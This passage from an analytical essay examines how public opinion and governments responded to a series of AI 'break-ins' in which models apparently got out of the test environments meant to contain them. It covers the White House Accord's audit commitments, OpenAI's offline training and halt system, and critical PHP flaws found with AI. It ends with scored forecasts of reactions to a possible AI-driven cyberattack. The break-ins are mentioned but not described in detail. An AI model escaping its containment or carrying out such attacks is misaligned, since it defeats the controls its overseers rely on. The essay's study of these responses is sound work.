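The parties disagree less about what to do. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said they wanted strict regulation, and similar shares of each told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority.

Even where concern rose, no poll can separate the effect of the break-ins from that of the warnings that came with them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links its poll to warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes opinion in Britain after a week of such warnings. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, the companies reassured the public. When the people who build a technology say it could kill everyone, the public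 has a reason to worry even without a break-in.

Separating the effect of the break-ins from that of the warnings would require a survey from August, after the first disclosures but before the warnings of mid-September. The Rutgers survey comes closest. Its total was flat compared with late 2024, which is slight evidence that the break-ins alone changed few people's views. But confidence could have risen and then fallen between the two readings.

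### What governments and companies did

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Claims Journal describes the accord as voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments of models and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. Deadlines followed in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

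The AI companies agreed to outside checks about two months after the first disclosures, much as American utilities set up their own inspectors within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. The public wanted much more, since 86% supported *requiring* companies to meet independent standards even if that slowed development, and only 9% were opposed.

One likely reason for the gap is that the government faced no rival with a clear position on AI comparable to the Greens' position on nuclear power in Baden-Württemberg. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party on the issue, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Some Democrats demanded more, including Senator Chris Van Hollen, who called for mandatory safeguards and testing. But candidates from both parties campaigned against AI's expansion, so voters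 angry about AI had no obvious party to support.

The Accord does not seem like an overreaction. The break-ins did little harm, so the case for a response rests on what they revealed about future ones. Even an engineer who had firmly believed that test environments contain models would have had to reconsider after break-ins at several companies. Paying an outsider to check the arrangements is a modest response to that evidence. OpenAI has gone further and now runs its frontier training with no live internet access. It also has a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

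The response may still prove to be an underreaction if several of the six companies don't have auditors by the end of December. If all of them do, it will roughly match what that confident engineer would have asked for. The commitments would also be easy to undo, because they are voluntary and destroy no capacity. That is an advantage if the break-ins prove to have been a passing problem, but otherwise a weakness.

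Britain has moved more slowly but has a larger aim, an international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. Governments agreed on treaties much faster after Chernobyl, but they had existing guidelines to work from.

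### The PHP flaws

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after searching the code with OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before administrators could install the fixes.

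The flaws could probably have done more harm than any of the summer's break-ins, but they would have scored no more than 1 or 2 on the scoring sheet because they had no identifiable victims, no machine was acting on its own, and experts understood the problem well enough to fix it. In this case, the number of people exposed, which belongs beside the score, matters far more than the score.

The flaws did get attention, mainly from people who run websites. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Many people would have run into these limits without hearing much about the danger behind them. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation.

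The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry drew similar notice, worrying engineers far more than the public. The share of websites that had installed the fixes after a week would show much better than a national poll whether people had taken the break-ins seriously. In any case, all the polls above ended before 21 October, so none could have picked up a reaction.

### A forecast that is still open

Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* summarises a 9 October Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a backlash. The executives fear an AI-driven cyberattack that disrupts banking, internet access, electricity or water, and industry insiders said one could occur within six to 12 months, meaning between April and October 2027. That statement can't be scored because "could occur" is compatible with any outcome,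 but a forecast of the reaction can be scored if it defines the attack in advance.

The forecast below applies if, by 9 October 2027, a cyberattack cuts off power, water, banking or internet access for at least 100,000 Americans for a day or more, and official investigators conclude that an AI system carried out most of the break-in. If no such attack happens, the forecast lapses and does not count as correct.

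Such an attack would probably score between 6 and 9, because it would have visible victims, might take days to stop, and would likely leave officials disagreeing about who was responsible. A score in that range is high enough to justify using the nuclear base rates. But the AI record so far is much milder than the nuclear one, and there is no good reason to ignore either record.

| Step | Result |
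|---|---|
| Latest share expecting more harm than good | 53% |
| Most likely shift after a major nuclear accident at home | +15 points |
| Average shift in three AI cases (Tempe +10, Cruise 0, break-ins −2) | +3 points |
| Midpoint of the two shifts | +9 points |
| **Forecast for the first Quinnipiac poll after the attack** | **62%** |

Giving the two records equal weight is a judgement. The AI cases involved the right technology, but none of them disrupted life for a whole city, as a nuclear accident can. An 80% range for the shift is zero to 20 points, which would put the share between 53% and 73%. The shift could be zero if people blame the attackers and not the technology, as the 52% who worry more about human misuse might well do. If Quinnipiac publishes a newer figure before the attack, the forecast should start from that. About half of the rise would probably remain a year later, leaving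 the share at 57% or 58%.

A probability of about 40% seems fair for the policy forecast. Of the five governments compared earlier, four either imposed new requirements or let reactors stay shut within two years of a nuclear accident. The US government imposed no binding new safety rule within a year of any of the three older AI cases (Tempe, Cruise and the chatbot deaths). Together, that makes four out of eight, or 50%. The break-ins can't be counted yet because their year runs until the summer of 2027. The forecast's one-year deadline and a president who opposes such rules both lower the estimate. Technology companies are already preparing for bills that would require emergency kill switches, which raises it because legislators tend to use proposals that are ready.

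A halt is much less likely. Two of the eight cases, Germany and Japan, led to a national shutdown of many reactors. But Germany had a phase-out plan ready and Japan's shutdown needed no new law, whereas AI development continues unless somebody acts to stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% of Americans thought it important to stay ahead of China. A halt also wouldn't remove the models that people have already downloaded.

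| Within a year of the attack | Probability |
|---|---|
| A leading AI company pauses some training or withdraws a model for at least a week | 85% |
| A binding federal rule or law on testing, incident reporting or emergency shutdown takes effect or is signed | 40% |
| The US government legally halts development of the most capable models for six months or more | 5% |

The figure of 85% rests mainly on OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, which followed incidents that did much less damage.

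The opinion forecast fails if the first poll shows any fall, or a rise of more than 20 points. This range applies to the published figure, so sampling error would not excuse a miss. A fall after an attack that left a city without water would be a strong reason to stop using nuclear base rates for this question. A rise of more than 20 points would mean that the quiet reaction to the break-ins was a poor basis for prediction, and that the nuclear record deserved more than half the weight. A legal halt would count heavily against the policy forecast, with a Brier score of 0.90. The 40% forecast for a binding rule is harder to refute, because it would score 0.36 if a rule came and 0.16 if none did. Only a series of such forecasts could show whether 40% was too high or too low.
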